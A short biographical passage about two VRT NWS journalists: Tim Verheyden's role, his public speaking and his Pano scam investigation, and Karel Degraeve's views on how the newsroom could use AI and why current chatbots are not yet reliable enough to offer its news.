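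VRT did not give Verheyden's job title in its report on the show. The closest description is still "senior reporter", in the International Journalism Festival's undated biography, which doesn't place him on a technology desk. Read My Lips offers him as a speaker and moderator in Dutch and English. He was evidently still associated with Pano in early 2026, when he spoke about the scam investigation.

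Karel Degraeve, another VRT NWS journalist who specialises in AI, works on how the newsroom itself should use the technology. Degraeve (2025), then the newsroom's innovation expert, argued in *AI and Journalism* that journalists must prepare for a future in which AI helps to process the news and tailors it to each user, and that journalistic talent would make a big difference. In June 2026, he told VRT that any chatbot offering its news would have to be fully reliable. He said current systems fell short, partly because most of the archive is video and audio, which are still difficult for them to process. Verheyden's documentaries and articles are mainly about what technology does to the public, although he spent a day on Degraeve's subject for "Shot by AI".
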